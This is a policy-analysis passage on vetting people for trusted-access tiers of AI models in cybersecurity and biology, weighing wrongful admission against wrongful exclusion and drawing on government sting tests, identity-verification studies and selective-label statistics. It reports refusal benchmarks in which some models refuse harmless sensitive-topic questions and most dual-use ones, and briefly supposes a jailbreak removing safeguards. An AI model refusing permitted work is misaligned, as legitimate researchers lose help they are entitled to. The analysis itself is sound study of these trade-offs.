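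If a jailbreak removed the safeguards, every ordinary account would become something like an unvetted tier, so the government could in principle have good reason to limit who used the model while Anthropic repaired the fault. But nationality is a very weak sign of malice. Suppose that 95% of the malicious applicants in the worked example were foreign, and so were 60% of the legitimate ones. A ban on foreigners would prevent 95% of the expected harm but refuse about 6,000 honest people, at a total cost of $65 million. Admitting everyone would cost $100 million, while ordinary vetting would cost only $25 million. The ban would prevent less harm once attackers obtained American identities.

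Critics focused on what defenders would lose. According to Fortune (2026), about 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, arguing that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that Americans would suffer too, since an attack on a large European bank would hurt the United States. If he is right, *B* for a foreign defender should include the benefit to American companies connected to that defender.

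Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey worried that customers abroad would switch from American companies to Chinese ones. He also thought people would find ways around an outright ban, so the authorities would lose control of the technology they were trying to restrict.

Anthropic's point about other models applies to defenders as well as attackers. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, both groups could have used it for that task, and withholding Fable 5 kept little from either. The critics' case therefore depends on work that only the newest models could do, such as the search that found 271 flaws in Firefox.

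After two weeks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The department lifted the controls within three weeks of the order, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and addressing them. Most foreign defenders had to wait until then. Nobody knows how many flaws they would have found in that time, and the short ban probably did less damage than a permanent rule would. But a bank that has suddenly lost access to its tools may hesitate to rely on them for its defences again.

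### What a refused biologist loses

Biology has no equivalent of Glasswing's count. The closest is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests which questions models refuse to answer. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions and sorted them by risk. They classed 249 as dangerous enough that models should refuse almost everyone who asks them, and 144 as questions that models should answer for any user. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses or measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these to the public but answer them for verified researchers.

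Those 149 questions roughly illustrate what a biology tier is for. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the 52 models tested, refused 96.4% of the dangerous and dual-use questions combined. Even if every question it answered was dual-use, it would still have refused about 90% of the dual-use set, so a virologist without an exemption would have been denied help with nearly all of those questions.

The same model also answered only 76.3% of the questions that should be open to everyone, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes clustered around harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which are the ones a virologist is most likely to ask. Part of a tier's value to such a scientist is therefore that it removes blocks nobody should face. Better default safeguards would also remove those blocks, which would lower *B* without making the scientist worse off.

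Other models would have answered, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which responded to 379 of the 398 dangerous and dual-use questions. As in cybersecurity, the availability of other models reduces both *B* and *H*. But the test recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether it was right. A wrong protocol can waste weeks of laboratory work, so a scientist who has to use a weaker model may lose more from its mistakes than from the questions it leaves unanswered.

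The value of a tier can also change without warning. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous and dual-use questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while the share that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. A laboratory using Gemini could therefore have needed a tier in July even if it hadn't in May.

Older rules on dangerous pathogens offer some evidence of how vetting affects research over several years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous, and required security checks on the people who handle them. In a 2010 PNAS paper, Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control.

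The numbers of papers and authors grew after 2002, and institutions collaborated more. But the funding spent per paper rose between two and five times. Authors also left the field and were replaced faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

The rules may explain only part of the fall in papers per dollar. The government sharply increased biodefence funding after 2001, and output rarely grows as fast as funding when funding rises suddenly. Some of the money went into secure laboratories and equipment, which produce no papers, and some went to newcomers who needed years to get started. Developing a vaccine also yields fewer papers per dollar than basic research. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in funding, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the rules.

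Even the part that the rules did cause does not measure false exclusion, because much of it would come from compliance work by scientists who passed the checks, such as record-keeping, locked storage and inspections. The study is a warning that vetting can burden admitted scientists more than the count of refusals suggests. An AI tier should burden them less, since using it does not require them to secure stocks of pathogens such as anthrax.

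### Who is most likely to be refused?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 9,000 of the legitimate applicants in the worked example come from established organisations and 990 are independent or work somewhere new. If the program refused 2% of the established group and 32% of the others, it would still refuse about 5% overall, and the company's figures would look the same. The smaller group would make up about a tenth of the legitimate applicants but nearly two-thirds of the false exclusions.

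The current rules probably favour organisations with money and a history, which can more easily provide company registrations, accreditations, client references and managed devices. An independent tester may be as honest as one at a large firm but have no employer to vouch for them, and a biologist without an institution can't apply to OpenAI's biology programs.

Scientists and defenders in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. Their institutions may be unable to afford international certificates, their company registers may not be online, and a reviewer in California may not recognise a respected local university. The companies admit people from abroad, and the organisations that Anthropic invited to join Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. But Anthropic chose them largely because many other organisations depend on them. A district hospital or a small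 public health laboratory would struggle to meet that criterion.

These applicants may also have the most to gain. A large bank that is refused access can hire consultants or run an open model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did. A laboratory that has two trained virologists and is tracking an outbreak may have nobody else to ask. Its *B* could then be higher than the bank's, which would justify accepting more doubt about it. But a program that requires the same documents from both penalizes the laboratory for missing paperwork and ignores its greater need.

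## How often do comparable vetting systems fail?

The worked example assumed that vetting admits 20% of malicious applicants and refuses 5% of legitimate ones. No AI company appears to have published either rate for its own program, but investigators and researchers have tested other systems that check strangers before giving them something dangerous or valuable. Some submitted false applications to see whether they were approved, and others counted how many genuine people failed the checks. Their results help show whether error rates like those in the example are realistic.

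### Radioactive materials

Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and engineers use them to find flaws in welds. A terrorist could put the same materials in a dirty bomb, which spreads them with ordinary explosives. An American buyer therefore needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its licensing role. Like an AI company vetting users, the licensing office must decide whether a stranger with a plausible purpose is telling the truth.

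The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has tested this system three times with fictitious companies. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to the Senate, describes the first test. Investigators registered two companies that did no business and applied for one licence from the NRC and one from a state. The NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections to the form, and the licence arrived about four weeks after the application. The NRC's guidance gave examiners 12 screening criteria, such as whether a web search turned up a real business, but required examiners to follow up on them only if something seemed suspicious. The state's examiner said she would visit the company before deciding, and the investigators withdrew that application because the company had no office.

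The NRC suspended its licensing program when it learned the result, and it later told examiners to visit every applicant they did not know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test with three companies, each with an empty rented space. Officials looked closely during their visits to two of the companies, and neither got a licence. The third company got one after the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business.

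Over the two tests, GAO obtained two licences from five applications, a success rate of 40%. That is far too small a sample to establish a rate. Even if GAO had chosen the licensing offices at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. But GAO picked the first two offices partly because they were near Washington, and the NRC changed its procedures between the tests.

The third test targeted sellers rather than licensing offices. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators showed forged licences to two American sellers, and both shipped the material. GAO refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the seller. Neither seller had to check the licence with the regulator. A foreign seller did check, although no US rule required it to and it risked losing the sale. The state recognised the forgery and contacted the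 FBI. The regulator's account, NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, also reports two successful orders and one that failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent.

A single enquiry to the issuer caught a forgery that two sellers had missed when they read the document. GAO had recommended in 2016 that the NRC require such enquiries. The commissioners failed to agree on a rule in March 2024, and the recommendation was still open two years later. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) also reports that the NRC has not added the security features GAO asked for to its licences. An AI company can change its rules much faster than a regulator can, but it may choose not to because, like the sellers, it earns money from the customers it approves.

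The closest parallel for AI tiers is the front organisation. Anthropic's preference for evidence that its staff can look up in a public registry would help against forged papers, but less against GAO's first two companies, which investigators had properly incorporated. A request to see the business at work exposed a shell company, but none of the AI programs' published application steps includes a visit. Anthropic asks small testing firms for a redacted contract or client reference, which serves a similar purpose if someone contacts the client.

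GAO did not try to measure the opposite error, so we can't tell from its tests how many legitimate applicants, such as hospitals and builders, waited months for a licence or gave up after the NRC tightened its checks.

### Firms that sell companies

A shell company has no real business, and criminals can use one to hide who owns money. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers, the same KYC duty that banks have. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms comply by emailing more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries, sending more than 7,400 requests to set up a company.

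One of the researchers explained in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that they had posed as 21 fictitious customers. These ranged from low-risk customers to would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. Because the experiment was randomised, the researchers could compare how firms treated different kinds of customer without worrying that the riskier ones had written to laxer firms.

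The standards required firms to ask for notarised photo identification. EGAP's summary of the research, *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, reports that in 48% of replies, the firm did not demand proper identification. In 22% of replies, the firm asked for no identity documents at all.

The 48% figure covers only firms that replied, so it should not be read as the share of malicious customers who would get a company. Firms that ignored the email may have been suspicious or just busy. If half the firms had not replied, for example, and all of them would have refused, the figure would fall to 24% of all attempts. The true rate could also be higher, because the researchers recorded which documents each firm requested, not whether it would have spotted a false one. Some firms that asked for a passport might have accepted a forgery.

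Another reason the 48% does not carry over to the AI tiers is that OpenAI and Anthropic build an identity check into the application for individuals, so an employee can't forget to ask for one. Reviews of organisations rely more on people, and a reviewer might skip the call to a client reference, much as some company-formation firms don't ask for a passport.

EGAP also notes that firms' compliance seems to depend critically on how closely their governments regulate and audit them. The government takes part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, but that is different from auditing the reviewers. AI companies do have a stronger commercial reason to be careful than these firms, since few people could name the firm that registered a criminal's shell company.

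The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to over 12,000 requests. Findley et al. (2022) compared the results with a record of how each country's rules had changed, to see whether stricter rules make firms behave more strictly. In the initial results, rules and behaviour matched in some important areas, so tighter rules may do some good even if many firms ignore them.

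### Remote identity checks on genuine people

The ID-and-selfie checks for individual AI tiers use software to compare the selfie with the photo on the document. Government agencies use very similar products, so we have much better data on this step than on any other part of vetting.

The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to try five commercial products for verifying identity remotely between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used all five on their own phone, in random order. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) counted how often each product rejected someone whose ID was genuine and belonged to them.

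The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. A rejection could come from a problem at any step, such as a blurred photo or a failure to recognise the document or match the face. GSA planned to analyse further which step caused the most problems.

If the identity check in the worked example had the best product's error rate, it alone would turn away about 1,050 of the 9,990 legitimate applicants, at a cost of about $10.5 million ($10,000 each). The example assumed that the whole vetting process would refuse only 5% of them, or about 500, which looks optimistic for a program that gives applicants only one attempt.

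A second attempt could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on why people are rejected. If every rejection had a random cause, such as a passing shadow, allowing two attempts would cut the best product's error rate from 10.5% to about 1%. But someone with a scratched licence or an old phone camera might fail every time. Fatima and colleagues never told participants whether they had passed, so the study can't show how many would have succeeded on a second try. The study also excluded anyone who gave up before finishing all five products. Those people may have found the technology harder to use, so the true error rates could be higher.

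Rejection rates differed between groups. One product rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of those with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected 14.6% overall but fewer than 10% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. A vetting program with a disparity like the first product's would reject a larger share of Black defenders than white ones before a reviewer had read about their work.

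Fatima and colleagues called a product equitable if no group's error rate differed from the overall rate by more than chance could explain. This test is sensible but allows fairly large gaps. For the best product, group error rates from 6% to 15% passed, so it would still have counted as equitable if it had rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three more products had error rates for that group close to the upper limit. A larger study might have found more products unfair, or shown that the differences were due to chance.

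In an earlier demonstration, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, and found that error rates differed by age. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that six "active" systems, a type that tends to use video, had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. An experienced security manager of 55 could therefore be about twice as likely to fail the check as a young recruit.

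We can't apply these numbers directly to OpenAI's checks. GSA kept the five products anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether Persona, the company OpenAI uses, supplied one of them. The products may also have improved since 2024. Some applicants to an AI tier will be security professionals with good phones and plenty of practice with such checks. But the AI programs accept people from many countries, while the GSA study used American identification cards.

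### Remote identity checks on false documents

The GSA study did not measure how many false documents each product accepted. A product can have a low rejection rate because it accepts too many of them, and one that approved everybody would have ranked first.

The US Department of Homeland Security tests how often document-checking systems reject genuine IDs and accept fake ones. In an earlier demonstration, it ran 1,000 genuine American ID cards and 1,000 fakes through 12 systems. It withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The department's Arun Vemury would say only that the error rates were "quite large."

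DHS released more results from a second round of tests in 2025, which covered seven systems that validate ID documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fake documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one system met the minimum on every measure. Systems that match a selfie to the photo on a document did better, with 10 of 16 meeting the minimum.

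The results for individual systems show that looking at only one type of error can mislead. One system rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents, which would look excellent in a study like GSA's, but it accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. A fake was at least three times as likely to pass that second system as a genuine document, so a reviewer who trusted its approvals would have done worse than one who ignored them.

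However, a malicious applicant can use a genuine ID. Suppose that four of the ten malicious applicants in the worked example use false IDs and the other six use their own. The system that accepts 13.8% of fakes would stop about three and a half of the four impostors, but nearly all of the other six would pass. The identity check would therefore admit about 65% of malicious applicants, and about 60% even if it caught every fake.

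To bring that figure down to the 20% in the example, the rest of the vetting would have to stop about two-thirds of the malicious people who pass the identity check, using only their affiliation, record and stated purpose.

### Access to dangerous pathogens

The select-agent rules that followed the anthrax letters bar certain people from handling the listed pathogens and toxins. The barred groups include fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and most citizens of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The FBI checks each person's records before a laboratory can give them access, and again when the approval expires.

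This FBI check is the closest existing system to a KYC check for biology. It is more consistent than a reviewer's opinion of a research proposal, because two officials who look at the same criminal record should reach the same answer. But the FBI can apply its list of disqualifying criteria correctly and still misjudge what someone will do. It may reject a harmless scientist over a 20-year-old conviction or approve a dangerous insider who has a clean record. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the warning signs were in his psychiatric history, which a search for criminal convictions would not have found.

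The FBI refuses only a small share of the people it assesses, but we can infer very little about its accuracy from that. Suppose it assessed 10,000 people and refused 50. All 50 might have been harmless, and several of the 9,950 it approved might have been planning an attack. A low refusal rate could mean that few dangerous people apply, that laboratories don't put forward anyone likely to fail, or that the check misses most of the people it should catch. GAO could count how many of its applicants were wrongly approved because it knew they were fictitious, but the FBI doesn't know which of the people it assesses are dangerous.

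In an authorised test in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that most suppliers of synthetic DNA filled orders their screening should have stopped.

### Why catching eight spies means failing 1,600 innocent people

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while they answer questions, in the hope that lying will change them. It tries to detect deception directly, which is closer than an identity check to what an AI company would like to know. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Academies calculated what would happen if an agency used such a test to look for spies among its staff.

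The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies. At the assumed accuracy, which was hypothetical and generous to the polygraph, about 1,600 of the 9,990 innocent employees would also fail. About one in 200 people who failed would be a spy.

The test in this example is not useless. It fails 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as anyone else. But there are 999 innocent employees for every spy. In terms of odds, the calculation is

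*odds of being a spy after failing = (1 ÷ 999) × (80% ÷ 16%) ≈ 1 ÷ 200*

Failing the test would be much stronger evidence of spying if spies were common, even if the test were no more accurate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the test would catch 800 of them and fail 1,440 innocent people, so more than a third of those who failed would be spies.

If there were only 10 spies and the agency wanted half of the people who failed the test to be spies, it would need a test that caught eight spies and failed only eight innocent people. That is an error rate of 0.08% among the innocent, 200 times lower than the committee assumed. The identity products in the GSA study wrongly rejected at least 10% of genuine people, although matching a genuine person to a genuine card is an easier task.

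The agency could instead set the test to fail fewer people. The committee calculated that a setting that failed only about 40 innocent employees would catch two spies and miss the other eight. It concluded that agencies using polygraph screening had to choose between wrongly suspecting too many loyal employees and missing too many spies.

Whether the choice is that bad depends on what each error costs. Suppose an AI program with 10,000 applicants had the same error rates, and each wrongly refused applicant lost a benefit worth $10,000, as in the earlier example. The table compares the total cost of error for two levels of added harm.

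| Setting | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Cost if H = $10 million | Cost if H = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | about 1,600 | $36 million | $18 million |
| Lenient | 8 | about 40 | $80 million | $8.4 million |
| No test | 10 | 0 | $100 million | $10 million |

The company should use the strict setting if the harm is $10 million, even though 199 of every 200 people it refuses are innocent. If the harm is $1 million, the strict setting costs more than having no test, and the lenient setting costs slightly less than either.

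By the same calculation, a reviewer who investigated 200 flagged applicants would expect to find only one attacker, and may come to distrust a test that is in fact good. After a year, the reviewer could easily start approving flagged applicants by habit. The official who accepted GAO's assurances in 2016 may never have dealt with a fictitious company before.

### From other gates to AI tiers

The second-best document checker in the DHS test accepted just under 5.7% of fakes, and GAO obtained licences for two of its five front companies. If these rates applied to an AI program and the two checks failed independently, a front organisation with a false ID would pass both about 2% of the time.

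That figure is almost certainly too low. Multiplying the pass rates is valid only if the checks' results are independent, and an attacker who has prepared well for one check has probably prepared for both. Suppose that each of two checks passes 20% of malicious applicants. If the results are independent, only 4% pass both, but if the same well-prepared applicants pass each time, 20% still get through and the second check stops no one else. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, could have passed an identity check, an employment check and a skills review, all with true information.

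Each added check excludes more honest people, who may fail each one for a different reason. If 10.5% of them fail the identity check and 5% of the rest fail an affiliation review, about 15% fail overall. A company that adds checks because each looks useful by itself could therefore raise false exclusion a lot while barely reducing false admission.

The applicants also differ. GAO's investigators used only public information and made little effort to seem convincing, so a determined group might have done better. Many cybercriminals would probably do worse or never apply. A tier for testing power grids may attract a few well-funded attackers, while one for routine malware analysis may attract many careless ones. The same check would then have a different error rate in each tier.

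None of these tests covers the evidence that matters most for skilled cyber work. When a testing firm applies, Anthropic accepts a credit in the CVE list as evidence. Earning one honestly requires finding a real flaw, so a credit may be harder to fake than a business with no customers. But we don't know how many malicious applicants could present one, and professionals who turned to crime might have several.

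Unlike most of these gatekeepers, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor the people they admit and cut them off. A seller of radioactive material loses control of it on delivery, and a firm that has registered a shell company may never hear from the owner again. If monitoring prevented half of the harm that malicious members would otherwise do, a program that admitted 40% of malicious applicants would lead to no more harm than an unmonitored one that admitted 20%. The same vetting failure rate can therefore be tolerable for an AI tier and unacceptable for a dirty-bomb ingredient. But a company can't count on that reduction until it has measured how much misuse its monitoring catches, and how soon.

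## Why can a program's own records not show how accurate its vetting is?

Unlike GAO, an AI company doesn't know which of its applicants are malicious. It has far more applications than GAO sent, and logs of what members did after it admitted them, but it can't determine from these records how often it admits malicious people or refuses legitimate ones.

### What refused applicants would have done

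When a company refuses an applicant, nobody finds out how that person would have used the tier. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the company sees outcomes only for the people it admits. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem at a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the AI would have approved.

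The name comes from a 2017 study by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who used bail decisions as an example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have come back for a hearing. Medicine has a similar problem when doctors order a definitive test for only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that problem to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

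In the worked example, the program admits two of 10 malicious applicants and refuses about 508 people, 500 of them legitimate. Even if monitoring catches both malicious members, the company can't tell how many of the 508 were malicious. Its records are consistent with having admitted anywhere from 0.4% of malicious applicants, if all 508 were malicious, to 100%, if none were. The true figure is 20%.

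The company can learn more from its records about false exclusion. Even if all 508 refused applicants were legitimate, the program wrongly refused no more than about 5.1% of its legitimate applicants. When malicious applicants are rare, nearly everyone refused is legitimate, as in the polygraph calculation, so the refusal rate is close to the rate of false exclusion. But the company has to assume that malicious applicants are rare, and the figure leaves out legitimate people who never applied.

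A company can also use its records to test a stricter rule, such as requiring a professional certificate, by counting the members who lack one and checking whether the known misusers are among them. It can't test a looser rule this way, because it has no members who would have qualified only under that rule. OpenAI's biology programs admit only institutions, so their records can't show what independent biologists would do with the same access.

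Even the test of a stricter rule assumes that each person's outcome does not depend on how the decision was made or on decisions about other people. D'Amour explains that the standard analysis makes this assumption. Reselling access breaks it, because refusing one attacker achieves little if another member sells them the same access.

### Remedies from lending and the courts

Lenders try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method assumes that a refused applicant would have behaved like an accepted one with the same recorded details. This fails when something outside the data influenced the decision. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment, even though the lender's scoring model favours the loan. An AI company would have the same problem if a reviewer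 refused a firm after an odd phone call and didn't record why.

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable. When unrecorded factors matter, the estimate depends entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the model behind it is suitable.

Some researchers look for a trait that predicts repayment but doesn't influence the lender's decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines an earlier study, co-written by Bücker, of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. As this trait, the earlier study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, which had almost no effect on the bank's decision but also barely predicted default.

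With such a weak predictor, the data could not show how selective the bank had been. Among applicants with the same recorded details, the odds of acceptance for good borrowers could have been 1.6 times or about 630,000 times the odds for bad ones.

The bank had a better predictor, the credit bureau score, but had already used it to choose its borrowers. Bücker proves that this generally happens when a lender selects people by predicted default, because its scoring model will use any trait that improves the prediction in a form the model can handle. Data on about 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club contained no usable trait either. An AI company would have the same problem, because its reviewers should already be using any reliable sign of malice that could serve to check their work. It would also have far fewer bad outcomes to learn from, only two in the worked example.

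The German bank accepted 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63.4% of existing ones. The method therefore used a few accepted newcomers to represent many refused ones, and it counted one accepted applicant as 307 people. If an AI program's rules exclude a whole group, no admitted user can represent that group.

Lenders can also see what refused applicants do elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to follow both accepted and refused applicants over time. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and the refused applicants defaulted more often than the accepted ones.

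An AI company can do something similar on a small scale, because refused applicants may keep using its ordinary models. But the default safeguards block the relevant work, and the company can infer little about intent from a blocked request. If the applicant switches to a downloaded model, the company can't observe what they do with it. Two companies could share information about people whom one refused and the other admitted, but they would learn about misuse only if the company that admitted them detected it.

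Courts offer another approach, because some judges release more defendants than others. If judges receive similar cases, the defendants a lenient judge releases give some idea of how those jailed by a stricter judge would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. With weaker assumptions, researchers can calculate only a range.

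Reviewers at an AI company may also differ in leniency, but they work under the same rules, so even the most lenient can't admit someone the rules exclude. Comparing reviewers is even harder because misuse is rare. If one reviewer admitted two malicious people among 5,000 applicants and another admitted one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Misuse that nobody detects

The records of admitted users have a different gap, because the company can count only the misuse it discovers. In a tier that allows exploit development, a penetration test and a real attack may produce identical logs, since the difference is whether the system's owner agreed. A user can also take a finished exploit and use it where the company can't see. If an organisation is exempt from data retention, the company can't review that organisation's past requests when a suspicion arises later.

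The most careful malicious users are the least likely to be caught. Suppose a program has 100 malicious members, and monitoring catches 90% of the 50 careless ones but only 2% of the 50 careful ones. The company would find 45 careless users and one careful one. It would miss 54 people, 49 of them careful. If it then changed its vetting to keep out people like those it had caught, it would mainly stop users its monitoring would have caught anyway.

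Better monitoring can also make vetting look worse. If a company raised its detection rate from 10% one year to 50% the next, it would find five times as much misuse among the same members. Someone comparing the two figures for misuse might conclude that reviewers had become careless.

Some apparent misuse will be innocent, so a company that counted every flagged member as a false admission could greatly overstate its mistakes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms raised by systems that watch AI agents for unsafe actions were false. Those systems judged agents, not customers, so the rates may not apply to a trusted-access tier.

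Yan and colleagues also point out that safe behaviour a monitor accepts may look quite different from safe behaviour it wrongly flags. The same is probably true of applicants. A company that studies its honest members, most of whom had standard credentials, may learn little about recognising an honest applicant with unusual ones.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a program has *n* members and has never found any misuse. Let *u* be the share of members who misuse the tier and *d* the share of those misusers whom the company detects. If members act independently, the chance of finding no misuse is *(1 − du)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *u* at which this chance falls to 5%:

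*(1 − du)ⁿ = 0.05, so u ≈ 3 ÷ (dn)*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the company detects all misuse, the bound is *3 ÷ n*, so if it finds no misuse among 3,000 members, the misuse rate is probably below 0.1%. If it detects only a tenth of misuse, the same record is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, or 30 malicious members.

The table shows how many clean members a company would need in order to establish, with 95% confidence, that the misuse rate is below the admission threshold when the tier is worth $10,000 to each legitimate user.

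| Added harm per malicious user | Admission threshold | Clean members needed if all misuse is detected | Clean members needed if a tenth is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 billion | About 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI was expanding its cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A record of no detected misuse among that many people could be reassuring about moderate harms if OpenAI caught nearly all misuse. But it could not rule out a misuse rate far above the threshold for a tier whose misuse might cause a catastrophe.

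A clean record also doesn't show that vetting was the cause. If the program in the worked example admitted everyone, one member in 1,000 would be malicious, compared with about one in 4,750 after vetting. If a tenth of misuse were detected, a program with 3,000 members would have a 74% chance of a clean record without vetting and a 94% chance with it. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that the company had checked anyone.

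Counting members can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 3,000 people joined through 40 approved organisations, the company made only 40 vetting decisions. Even if it could detect every malicious organisation, a clean record would be consistent with up to about 7% of the organisations it approves being malicious. New members also add little evidence, because someone who joined last week has had little time to misuse the tier.

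### Approvals, refusals and appeals

A high approval rate could mean that most applicants are honest or that the check is weak, as with the FBI's checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens. A program's refusals could include suspected attackers, people with missing documents and people who applied from the wrong account. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so one person could add two refusals and an approval to the totals. That person may have been honest, or may have found more convincing evidence for a false story.

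Successful appeals are no better as a measure of error, as the figures for ordinary account bans show. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore overturned 3.3% of appealed bans, but only 0.12% of all bans. If 3.3% of the unappealed bans were also wrong, the total would be about 47,000 mistaken bans, not 1,700.

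We have no good reason to choose either number. The higher figure could be far too high, because honest users may be more likely to appeal than people running fake accounts, who can open new ones. But some honest users give up, and a reviewer may uphold a mistaken ban, so the lower figure could be far too low. Some of the 1,700 may also have been malicious users who persuaded Anthropic to reinstate them.

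For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded went from 4.2% to 2.9%, then to 3.3%. This could reflect changes in the quality of the bans, in who appealed or in how reviewers judged the appeals. A ban also doesn't always indicate malice, since Anthropic may ban someone for using its services from an unsupported region.

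Appeals from a vetted program would be at least as hard to interpret. In mid-2026, Anthropic offered the same appeal route to refused applicants and to approved users whose legitimate work was still being blocked, so a count of successful appeals would have combined vetting errors with classifier errors.

Anthropic's instructions for its cyber program give target review times but not the number of applications, approvals, refusals, appeals or withdrawals. OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of individuals gives the size of its program but not the number of people it turned away. For each tier, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how many failed a fixed rule, how many a reviewer refused on judgement, how many got in later and how many lost access. Separate figures for independent applicants and for each country would show which groups are refused most often. These figures could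 set an upper limit on how many applicants were wrongly excluded, but they could not show how many malicious people got in.

### When attackers learn the rules

Even an accurate error rate for last year's applicants might not hold this year. In the earlier example, 60% of legitimate applicants but only 20% of malicious ones held a post at a recognised institution. If malicious applicants learned that such a post matters and 50% of them came to hold one, legitimate applicants would be only 1.2 times as likely as malicious ones to hold a post, down from three times. The old records would not show this change, and new ones would show it only if the company caught some of the malicious applicants it had approved.

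Published rules help both honest and malicious applicants prepare. Keeping them secret would slow malicious applicants down, but some could still learn about the rules from their own refusals or from people the program had admitted.

The programs also keep changing. Anthropic's move to three cyber tiers in October 2026 changed the checks and added its Mythos models, which may attract more capable attackers. A clean record from July would cover different applicants, who had passed a different check to use weaker models. To judge the new tiers by the *3 ÷ n* rule, Anthropic would have to start counting again from October.

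## What tests could measure vetting accuracy?

A company can arrange for some new applications to come from people whose intentions it already knows, since it can't tell which past applicants were malicious. It can also have two reviewers judge the same file, admit some borderline applicants at random, or compare two methods of catching misuse. A search of public sources found no AI company, government institute or auditor that had published the results of such a test on a trusted-access tier. Anthropic has published tests of its cyber tiers, but they measure what users can do once admitted rather than who gets admitted.

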